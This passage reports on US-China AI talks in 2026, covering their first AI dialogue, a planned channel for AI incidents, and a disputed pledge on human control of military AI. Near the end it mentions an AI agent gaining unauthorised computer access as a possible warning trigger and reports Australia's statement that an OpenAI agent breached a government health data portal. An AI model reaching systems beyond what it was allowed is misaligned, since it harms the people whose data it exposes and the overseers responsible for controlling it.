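The talks so far aim to avoid accidents rather than set common standards. In September, the American and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive". A spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said follow-up work would continue within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement brings officials together regularly, but it could also lead them to use AI safety as leverage in tariff disputes. Relations were already tense. Less than two weeks before the dialogue, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, which China called "groundless", according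 to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

After a summit in Washington later that month, the US and China said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold another dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The agreement would not affect civilian models like Tern or Kimi K3.

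The incident channel could be more useful, but both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the governments would then need to agree on a threshold for warning each other and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He suggests that a warning could be triggered if an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. The United States has no general federal duty to report such incidents, so its officials might learn of one too late to warn anybody. Other countries would need warnings too. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, and it would not have received a warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing.
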